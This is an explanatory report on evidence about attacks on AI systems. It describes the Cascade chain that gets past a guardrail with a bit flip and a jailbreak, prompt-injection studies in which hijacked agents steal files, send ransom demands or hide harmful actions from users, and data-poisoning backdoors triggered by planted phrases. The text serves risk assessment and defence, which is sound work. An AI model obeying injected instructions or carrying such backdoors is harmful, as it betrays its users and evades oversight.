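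### Cascade: a chain with calculated links

In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) followed up on the argument in their 2024 survey that flaws in different layers can combine. They examined whether an attacker could get a harmful answer from a pipeline with several safeguards. A *query enhancer* rewrites each request, which tends to break the careful wording that jailbreaks depend on. A *guardrail* model then checks whether the request is safe, while a separate copy of the request goes to the model that writes the answer.

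In their chain, a software flaw crashes the enhancer, and the pipeline skips it. A bit flip then changes the guardrail's copy of the request so that it looks harmless. The other copy is intact and carries a jailbreak to the answering model. The evidence for the three links differs:

| Link | Evidence | Success rate used |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the enhancer | Published flaws in common AI software | None, so in effect 100% |
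| Flip a bit in memory | Rates from other researchers' Rowhammer papers | 97.3% or 99.3% |
| Mislead the guardrail once the bit has flipped | Tests with altered inputs on 50 harmful requests | 72%, 82% or 94%, depending on what the flip changes |
| Jailbreak the answering model | Attack text generated for 41 of 50 requests | 82% |

The guardrail and jailbreak tests measured how models responded. For the flips, the researchers cite a fault-injection tool that alters a running model in software, and they took the odds of causing a real flip from other papers. They then multiplied the rates. The best variant with the lower flip rate gives

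> 0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75.

This is the chance that every step would succeed if the steps were independent and the enhancer always crashed. If it crashed only half the time, the result would be about 0.38. The 97.3 per cent comes from an attack on DDR5, the memory that ordinary processors use, but a guardrail may well keep its input in a GPU's memory. The researchers also found that the guardrail normally stopped only 63 per cent of the harmful requests that the answering model failed to refuse. Some of the apparent evasions therefore needed no bit flip, unless the guardrail would have blocked all 50 test requests.

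The attacker in *Cascade* knows the pipeline's design and can run programs on the same physical machine. The paper therefore does not support the 2024 survey's most alarming suggestion, an attack chain in which the attacker only had to send text. It does show that a guardrail can fail if something tampers with its copy of a request, a weakness that testing the guardrail with awkward questions would never reveal. The paper uses open models and publicly known software flaws, so its results do not depend on any one vendor's product, and it describes no vendor's response.

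### What argument had left open

Researchers had predicted much of this by reasoning. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues named page tables as a likely next target, and GPUBreach confirmed this. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reported their warning that attacks with more flips might overwhelm ECC, which GPUThor later did. The researchers who made these predictions knew the hardware extremely well and had just spent months attacking it.

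But the predictions included no numbers. "More flips might defeat ECC" would be true whether an attacker needed an hour or a century, and "a bit flip can change a model's answers" describes both a flip that left ResNet50 with 80.24 per cent accuracy and one that left it with 0.08 per cent. A team deciding whether to give up a tenth of its computing speed for ECC needs to know which of these cases it faces.

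Researchers discovered some conditions only when they tried to make their attacks work, including the number format of the weights, the memory manager's behavior and the difference in size between two experts. An asset-centric analysis of GPUHammer would probably have given the same entry for 16-bit and 32-bit weights, although the format determined whether the attack ruined the model.

### Claims that went beyond the tests

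Much of the publicity about GPUHammer presented ECC's protection against the attack as a test result. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* carried a report that once ECC was on, "the attack no longer worked", and Fudzilla's *Nvidia GPUs vulnerable to Rowhammer without ECC* (2025) similarly reported that it "fizzled". Lin and colleagues had argued that ECC would stop the attack because all eight flips were single-bit flips, but they had left attacks with ECC on to future work. Readers who mistook this argument for a test result had more confidence in ECC than the evidence justified.

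The University of Toronto's article lists medical imaging and fraud detection as applications that could be affected. That is a reasonable inference, but the researchers had tested five general image classifiers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* doesn't mention that the IOMMU must be off. The Next Web reported that GPUThor took over computers through all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers had done so only with the A6000. It also reported 387 double flips with ECC on, but the researchers had counted them with ECC off to estimate the errors ECC would have to handle.

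Researchers also overstate their own work. The abstract of the GATEBLEED paper gives 100 per cent accuracy for expert routing without mentioning that the experts had to differ by at least eight layers. In an NC State press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, one of the researchers, says the attack bypasses "all existing defenses designed for AI inference attacks". One such defence, differential privacy, limits how much any single example can affect a model during training. It should shrink the difference in confidence that the timing reveals, but the paper reports no test against a model trained that way. She also says that hardware flaws "cannot simply be patched with an update", although Lenovo's firmware had already dealt with the worst variants of this flaw. Elsewhere in the release, she more modestly calls the work a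 proof of concept.

Banerjee and colleagues call their chain an "end-to-end attack", but they calculated its reported success rates by multiplying separate figures. In their abstract, they also promise a second attack, in which an agent sends private data to a malicious application, but the paper contains no case study of it.

Each of these statements generalizes from one system under stated conditions to many systems. A security team can guard against this by checking the conditions in the original paper before changing a vulnerability class's rating.

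### Does Rowhammer usually fail in practice?

The later work partly supports lc's claim in the 2023 "POC or GTFO" post that Rowhammer usually fails because of technical details cloud engineers have chosen. Lin and colleagues caused no bit flips on several NVIDIA cards. NVIDIA also lets cloud providers divide some server GPUs so that each customer has separate memory channels, which prevents this way of tampering with a neighbour's data. On every card, the attacker must first get a program running.

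The record gives much less support to the idea that engineers have already chosen the right details. Two providers left ECC off by default, and three of the four cards on which GPUThor flipped bits were rented from the cloud. The attack also quickly became easier. Taking over a computer through an A6000 with ECC off took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method, most of it spent searching for a usable flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's about a year later. "Usually fails" fairly described public knowledge in 2023, but it would be a poor reason to exclude bit flips on shared workstation cards today.

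Attackers may still have no reason to use a demonstrated attack. In an exchange archived as Openwall's *CVE-2023-51767* (2025), Peter Gutmann argued that no real-life attacker has ever used Rowhammer or ever will, because there are millions of easier ways to get the same result. Another participant had pointed out that many supposedly proper solutions to Rowhammer had failed. Both can be right, since Gutmann was talking about how likely attacks are and the other participant about whether defences work.

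### What the demonstrations cost

The published accounts are more precise about machine time than about human labour.

| Demonstration | Authors | Equipment | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 3 | Three GPUs | 30 hours per bank, then about 30 minutes per model |
| GPUThor | 4 | One local GPU and three in the cloud | With ECC on, 1 to 1.5 days per bank for each data pattern |
| GATEBLEED | 7 | An Intel server and a desktop computer | 40 minutes to reproduce the results |
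| Cascade | 5 | Four-GPU cluster for the jailbreaks | 123 minutes on average per jailbreak |

A university laboratory or a medium-sized company could obtain the equipment, but the expertise was scarcer. An assistant professor, a second-year doctoral student and a fourth-year undergraduate built GPUHammer, and they nearly gave up after repeatedly failing to flip a single bit. Because GPU memory chips are soldered to the board, the team could not easily inspect what its programs were doing to them. Assistant Professor Gururaj Saileshwar compared the work to "hammering blind". If the team had given up, it would have had only a failed attack to report, even though the card was vulnerable.

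Repeating a demonstration takes far less work than inventing one. The GATEBLEED and GPUBreach researchers have published their code, and the GPUHammer team scheduled the release of theirs for August 2025. The Next Web gives 15 November 2026 as the release date for GPUThor. The company with the email assistant could hardly have invented GPUHammer in its three months before launch. But it could ask its cloud provider which card it will use, rent one that no other customer shares, and try the published code with the provider's permission. Attackers will be able to use the same code, so exploiting a vulnerability class that once required a research team may soon require only a cloud account.

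## How far a demonstration extends to the rest of its class

Suppose the company's team rents the card and uses the published code to flip a bit, or gets its own assistant to obey one injected email. Either result shows only that the attack worked on one card or one assistant on one day. The managers will want to know whether it works every time, on other models, under other conditions, and in the product as customers will use it. Researchers investigate these questions by repeating the attack, trying it on many systems, changing one condition at a time, or including the demonstration in an analysis of the whole product.

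### Repeating an attack

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

because the attacker fails overall only by failing every time.

The same formula shows that a run of failures proves little. Suppose the team sends the assistant 100 malicious messages and it obeys none. The highest success rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05 gives just under 3 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.) At that rate, an attacker who also gets 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time.

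The 95 per cent figure appears twice because the team picked the rate at which 100 tries nearly always produce a success, and the attacker also has 100 tries. A set of tests without a success therefore gives little assurance against someone who can make as many tries as the testers. To be 95 per cent confident that such an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the team would need about 5,800 tests without a single success. A script could run that many, but people writing each message by hand probably could not.

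In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much repeating attacks and developing new ones can change the success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of indirect prompt injection against AI agents in AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, an agent working on an ordinary task comes across data containing instructions for a harmful one. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

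The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and testing them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

Running the old attack thousands more times would only have made the 11 per cent estimate more precise. Confidence intervals account for random variation in the results of attacks that testers already have, but not for attacks that someone will write later, and here the gap between the two was 70 percentage points.

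CAISI also took five harmful tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single try and 80 per cent after repeated tries. The formula predicts almost 100 per cent, because if every task had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, all 25 tries would fail less than once in a billion times. The formula always overstates the effect of repeated tries when it is applied to an average of differing rates, and these tasks had very different rates. In a hypothetical example, single-try rates of 95, 90, 80, 20 and 0 per cent average 57 per cent. After 25 independent tries, the first four tasks would almost certainly have succeeded and the last would not, so the average would be about 80 per cent.

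The average also mixes very different harms. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. CAISI points out that stealing data had a low success rate but would matter far more than the harmless email, and that running a malicious script often succeeded and could do great damage. A team assessing impact should therefore report a success rate for each outcome.

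Independence can fail in other ways too. Later attempts may be less likely to succeed if the provider notices the first few and blocks the sender, or more likely if the attacker sees the assistant's replies and improves the wording. If the operator has set the model to choose the most likely next word every time, the same message will usually get the same answer, so a hundred repetitions amount to about one test. So do tests on a hundred customers with identical settings, since a message that works on one will probably work on nearly all. Rerunning a test therefore meets only part of RAND's call for evaluations that reflect chance. The team also has to vary the wording, the task and the account.

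### Many models and many attackers

Public competitions address two limits of a company's own testers, who share habits and blind spots and usually have only one product to attack. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI invited anyone to attack simulated agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, which included a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records and a sales agent that must not overcharge for insulin. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and participants got every model to commit every kind of forbidden behaviour.

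This competition's results can be reported as very different success rates, all of them correct. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4 per cent. The paper's own overall figure, which divides by user sessions, is 12.7 per cent. It combines 5.7 per cent for direct prompt injection with 27.1 per cent for indirect, so attacks were more successful by the indirect route, which is open to a stranger with an email account. The rates near 100 per cent in the paper's conclusion are the share of forbidden behaviours that at least one of many attacks could produce. A manager who hears one of these figures needs to ask what the researchers divided by.

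The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attack per behaviour produced 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models came close to 100 per cent. An attack written for one model can therefore work on a model its author never attacked. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful task, worked for 58 per cent of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

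Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A model used to check another's work may therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks if both come from the same developer.

A later competition measured the direction in which attacks transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two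 others.

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on a rerun | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-trained model requires exploiting something basic in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work only on weaker models. Whatever the reason, how far a demonstration extends to other models depends on which model was attacked. If the company's team practised on a free open model and its product ran on a robust one, success in practice would predict almost nothing about the product. Breaking the most robust model it could get would give the team good reason to worry about the rest.

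The top row is based on only 44 attacks, because few people managed to beat Claude Opus 4.5. With so few attacks, a measured rate of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, since a few skilled participants produced many of the successes and some submitted near-copies of one template. The largest group of near-copies, 63 attacks from one person, worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. This is strong evidence that one idea can work in many settings, but the group is closer to one independent observation than to 63.

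Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked against. This is expected when people try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, because some succeed by luck. An attack that works one time in three needs only one success to enter the collection, and will then fail two out of three reruns on average. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and say that repeated runs would have given steadier results. A team that borrows attacks from such a collection should measure their success rates again before relying on them.

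Neither competition drew its models at random from all AI agents, so the finding that every model failed is not an estimate of the failure rate for agents in general. In the later competition, attackers could also see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, although the 11 per cent rate rose substantially once CAISI's testers wrote new attacks.

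Capability was a poor guide to robustness in both competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same point about the later data, which CAISI helped to analyse. Analysts therefore need to test a newer, more capable model before assuming that it will resist injection better.

### Changing one factor at a time

Competitions show that success rates differ between models, but they are a poor way to find out why, because the models differ in many ways at once. An experiment that changes one factor and holds the others steady can support claims about how an attack's difficulty depends on that factor.

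Earlier work on data poisoning had generally assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute examined whether the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents. Poisoning one model cannot settle this, because 250 documents also make up a particular share of that model's training data, and either the number or the share could explain the result.

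The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard training set had about 20 tokens (small pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of clean text, which changed the poisoned share without changing the model size. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

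Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish afterwards. The measure was *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 counted as a clear success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

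The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's, but the attack did not weaken as the models grew. Its success therefore did not depend on the poisoned share of the text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the largest training set, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length, rather than 250. It was reasonable to expect larger models to be safer because clean text dilutes the poison, but that was wrong in this case.

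The target behaviour was narrow, however. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance that users would notice, and is very different from quietly leaking records as an agent. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a side experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

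Other experiments support the main result without relying on gibberish. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model already trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

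The result supports claims about models that nobody poisoned if their size lies between sizes the researchers tested, as it does for a model with 4 billion parameters. The pattern may well continue in a model a hundred times larger than the largest they tested, but the experiment cannot show that it does.

For the company with the email assistant, the study is relevant to the product manager's proposal to fine-tune the model on customers' stored email. The team should not dismiss poisoning just because a stranger's messages would be a tiny fraction of a huge archive. It should not adopt 250 as a safety limit either, because its model, its training stage and the behaviour it fears all differ from those in the study. It could find its own figure by fine-tuning test copies with 50, 100, 200 and 400 planted messages, then doubling the archive to see whether dilution helps.

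### A demonstration inside a risk assessment

A threat analysis that includes demonstrations can show which of its parts an attack has confirmed. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tried this on three versions of Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation, email or shared file containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads them when the victim asks an everyday question, such as which meetings are coming up.

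The researchers rated 14 threats with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. The impact of each threat is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A grid combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. Most of the attacks have the same likelihood because they all start with a message to the victim. The table gives the scores that follow from the researchers' description of a typical attack, and the scores they expected once an assistant had a set of defences.

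| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI researcher) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (an email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (months) |
| User's involvement | 2 (an everyday question) | 2 (an everyday question) |
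| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

Four threats were rated critical: opening the windows in the user's home, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads from one user to the next. Two more were rated very high and four high. These ten make up 71 per cent of the 14 threats, although the paper gives the figure as 73 per cent.

The researchers recorded real attacks on their own accounts and home devices, including one that opened a window. This is strong evidence that a stranger's calendar invitation could have physical effects. But some of the 14 entries rest on argument. Nassi and colleagues inferred phishing from an attack that made the assistant recommend a web link, and took disinformation from another researcher's earlier work. They reasoned that a worm could build on their theft of email data, but did not run one. Even the email theft sent out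 only a message's subject line. The table of ratings doesn't show which attacks were recorded and which were only argued for, so a reader who sees "critical" beside "worm" could easily assume that somebody had run one in a laboratory.

Their likelihood score also omits the attack's success rate. It measures how easy an attack is to prepare and launch, so an invitation that works once in a hundred tries gets the same score as one that works every time. Repeated runs like CAISI's would measure the success rate.

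With the defences in place, all 14 risks fall to medium or below. These lower ratings are judgements about what an attacker would need, and nobody attacked an assistant that had the proposed defences. The ratings are also sensitive to small changes in scoring, because the average score of 1.17 is just under 1.2, where the "moderately likely" band begins. If a computing graduate could get past the defences, the expertise score would rise from 1 to 2 and the average to 1.33, which would move six threats from medium back to high.

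Google received the findings in February 2025 and responded by adding more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. These only partly match the defences that the researchers had rated. Google says it reran the original prompts with many variations and confirmed that its protections worked, but its statement includes no success rates. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

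The company's team could copy the useful part of this approach by adding a column to its analysis that records whether each entry is based on a test of its product, a test of another product, or an argument. The managers could then see that an injected email had made the assistant forward a record, but that the claim that the attack could spread to other customers was still a prediction.

### Choosing which condition to test

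A team with limited time can also use its analysis to decide which test to run. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) criticised existing tools because those tools measure how well a model resists attack but ignore the system around it. They had experts score attacks that researchers had already demonstrated, and extended a program that draws *attack graphs*, diagrams of the conditions that must hold before an attacker can take each step. Even a short graph can show where a measurement would help most.

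Suppose a stranger can steal a record through the company's assistant only if three conditions hold. The malicious email has to get past the mail filter, the model has to obey it, and the application has to send the record without asking the customer. The analysts judge the probabilities as follows:

- The email gets past the filter: 0.5 to 0.9.
- The model obeys: 0.01 to 0.5.
- The application sends the record without asking: 0.6 to 0.8.

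If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is the product of their probabilities. The low estimates give 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.003, and the high ones give 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. That range is too wide to be of much use to the managers. The team has time to measure one condition before launch, and the table shows what it would gain from measuring each one.

| Condition measured | Range for the whole chain | High end divided by low end |
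|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003–0.36 | 120 |
| The filter, found to be 0.7 | 0.004–0.28 | 67 |
| The model's obedience, found to be 0.3 | 0.09–0.22 | 2.4 |
| Sending without asking, found to be 0.7 | 0.004–0.32 | 90 |

Measuring the model's obedience helps most because the analysts' high estimate for it is 50 times their low one. The ratio is 1.8 for the filter and about 1.3 for sending. When probabilities are multiplied, a condition's effect on the spread of the final range depends on the ratio between its high and low estimates, not the difference. A condition judged at 0.001 to 0.05 widens the range as much as the model's obedience does here, although it can look well understood because its estimates are less than 0.05 apart.

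A test's usefulness also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose the managers will make customers confirm every outgoing message only if the chance of theft is above 0.05. Measuring the filter cannot settle the choice, because for any result between 0.5 and 0.9, the range for the chain will still start below 0.01 and end at 0.2 or higher. Measuring the model's obedience will settle it unless the result falls between about 0.07 and about 0.17.

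A real measurement would have its own margin of error. If the model obeyed 30 of 100 test messages, its rate could plausibly be between 0.21 and 0.39, and the range for the chain would be about 0.06 to 0.28. That range is wider than the table indicates, but all of it is still above the managers' threshold. The team would also have to write test messages for its own model, as CAISI did, because testing with old attacks could greatly underestimate the rate.

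All these figures assume that the conditions are independent, which they may not be. An email bland enough to pass the filter may be too bland to steer the model, and multiplying separately measured rates would then overstate the danger. Cascade's calculated success rates depend on the same assumption. The team can avoid part of the problem by testing the model only with messages that have passed the filter, because the product of the two rates is then correct whether or not the conditions are independent.

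The team should also ask its analysts what they mean by a probability. A figure of 0.7 for the filter could mean that it lets through 70 of every hundred such messages at random, or that the analysts are 70 per cent sure it lets all of them through. Both readings give a single email the same chance of success. But a stranger who sends ten emails will almost certainly get one past the filter in the first case, while in the second, sending more emails does not improve the chance. The team can find out whether the filter treats such messages alike by sending a few.

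## What deployed systems and recorded incidents show

The company's team can learn from test emails how often an attack would succeed, but it needs evidence from systems in everyday use to judge whether anyone will attempt one. Most of this evidence concerns conventional software, where networks of sensors have recorded attacks for years. For AI systems, there are a few studies of working detectors and several catalogues of incidents.

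### How many software flaws attackers use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a vulnerability. Its data come from conventional software, so they offer only a baseline for thinking about AI. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues built the first version in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), using 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. Within a year of publication, security companies had seen attackers exploit 921 of them, or 3.7 per cent. The researchers also recorded which vulnerabilities had a proof of concept in Exploit DB, a public archive, and which had a *weaponized* exploit, meaning one in a ready-made attack toolkit.

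| Vulnerabilities | Number | Share exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With a public proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a weaponized exploit | 283 | 37.1% |

These figures imply that attackers exploited about 365 flaws that had a proof of concept in the archive and about 556 that had none. Attackers therefore exploited about 2.4 per cent of the flaws without one, a seventh of the rate for flaws with one. But the sensors recorded no attack on five out of six flaws with a public proof of concept. About 60 per cent of the flaws that attackers did exploit had none in the archive, so a team that waited for code to appear there would have overlooked them.

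Part of the difference may arise because researchers and attackers both favour popular products. When Jacobs and colleagues allowed for the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references to it, a public proof of concept was still associated with about 4.5 times higher odds of exploitation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). Odds 4.5 times higher correspond to a chance of about 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or about 53 per cent instead of 20 per cent. This correlation may arise because attackers copy public code, but it may also arise because they choose the same flaws as researchers for reasons that the model leaves out.

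Whether attackers exploited a flaw often depended more on the vendor than on the type of flaw. They exploited 21.2 per cent of the flaws in Microsoft products and 0.8 per cent of those in Apple or Google products. They also exploited a high share of the flaws that corrupt a program's memory, 11.7 per cent, but the researchers found no clear effect of this flaw type after controlling for other factors. If AI follows the same pattern, the assistant a company uses may predict attacks better than the vulnerability class does.

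Exploitation rates also depend on the period studied and on what researchers count as exploitation, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both. For a later version of EPSS, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found a rate of 6.4 per cent among 192,035 vulnerabilities. They counted every attempt that the sensors recorded from July 2016 to December 2022, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) quotes a rate of 2 per cent.

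The 2023 study also shows how often attackers targeted flaws that analysts rate as severe. In December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against almost 8,000 vulnerabilities. Those with a CVSS score of 7 or above made up 82 per cent of these and 58 per cent of all published vulnerabilities. High-scoring flaws were therefore more likely to be attacked, but the sensors recorded attempts that month against only about 6 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. CVSS base scores rate severity, whereas EPSS is designed to predict attacks. EPSS covered the same share of the attacked vulnerabilities by selecting only 7 per cent of all published ones.

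### What attackers did to deployed detectors

Much research on attacking AI relies on *gradients*. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would change the model's answer, so an attacker who can calculate it knows which pixels or words to alter to mislead the model. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, then looked for evidence from working systems.

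The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. The vast majority differed from anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers have known for decades. Other researchers have since collected more phishing pages, including a copy of Facebook's login form with the logo in capitals and a different font.

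The researchers saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. An attacker using gradients could keep altering a page until the detector confidently accepted it, and that page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues also published screenshots of only 100 evasive pages. Even if these were randomly selected and none involved a gradient, the true share of gradient-based attacks could still be nearly 3 per cent.

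Their second case study is Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers a spammer must get past. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many trial messages and learn from the results. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The detector's output combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change to a message affected the result. A researcher who fooled only the bottom layer's model would have shown much less about the whole detector than about that model.

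The third was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector with as few queries (attempts against the detector) as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might have preferred the third-place team's method, but research on such attacks usually compares them by number of queries, and this method needed almost twice as many. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

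The conference slides for the 2023 work end with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, which is more cautious than the paper's title. Later papers have sometimes repeated the finding without adding observations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites the 2023 work for the statement that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. The 2026 paper's own argument is based on how such detectors work. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients or send it trial queries, and they cannot freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend on one another.

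*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) provides newer observations and avoids part of the 2022 sample's problem. It analyses phishing messages that had got past all the automated defences and that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Most belonged to small, infrequent campaigns that gave the filters little data to learn from, and the attackers had usually registered their web domains long before sending anything. These tactics require patience but no access to a model. The sample still omits the most harmful messages, those that fooled both the filter and the recipient.

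### What the incident catalogues count

Catalogues of AI incidents cover many more kinds of system, but they mix attacks with incidents that were not attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of these sources, cites a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database, covering 1,366 distinct incidents. Many of these involved no attacker, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by an autonomous car. Contributors can record an incident's cause and the attacker's intent, but these fields are optional and people fill them in inconsistently. A search of the database for a particular attack method, like the one in the 2023 study, could therefore miss cases.

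MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has a more useful feature for this purpose. Since 2025 it has labelled each technique by its *maturity*, which means the level of evidence that someone has used it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
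- *Realized* means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A team could use these labels to separate what researchers have shown from what attackers have done, but the labels don't indicate frequency, because a single incident is enough for the top one. They also describe individual steps of an attack. For example, MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (data version 5.1.0) lists "active scanning" as a realized technique. This means that attackers have searched for AI systems to target, which is also an early step in many conventional intrusions, but it doesn't show that any of them went on to manipulate a model.

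ATLAS also contains case studies, 33 of them in version 5.0.0. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* describes these as real attacks on real systems, which is loosely true, though some come from tests that a system's owner arranged. In one, a *red team* (testers who play the part of attackers) devised inputs that evaded a model running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The number of case studies therefore does not measure how many criminals, or how many researchers, have attacked AI systems.

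Growth in the ATLAS catalogue is just as hard to interpret, because it may reflect more attacks, more contributors or both. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase helped add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit cases, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

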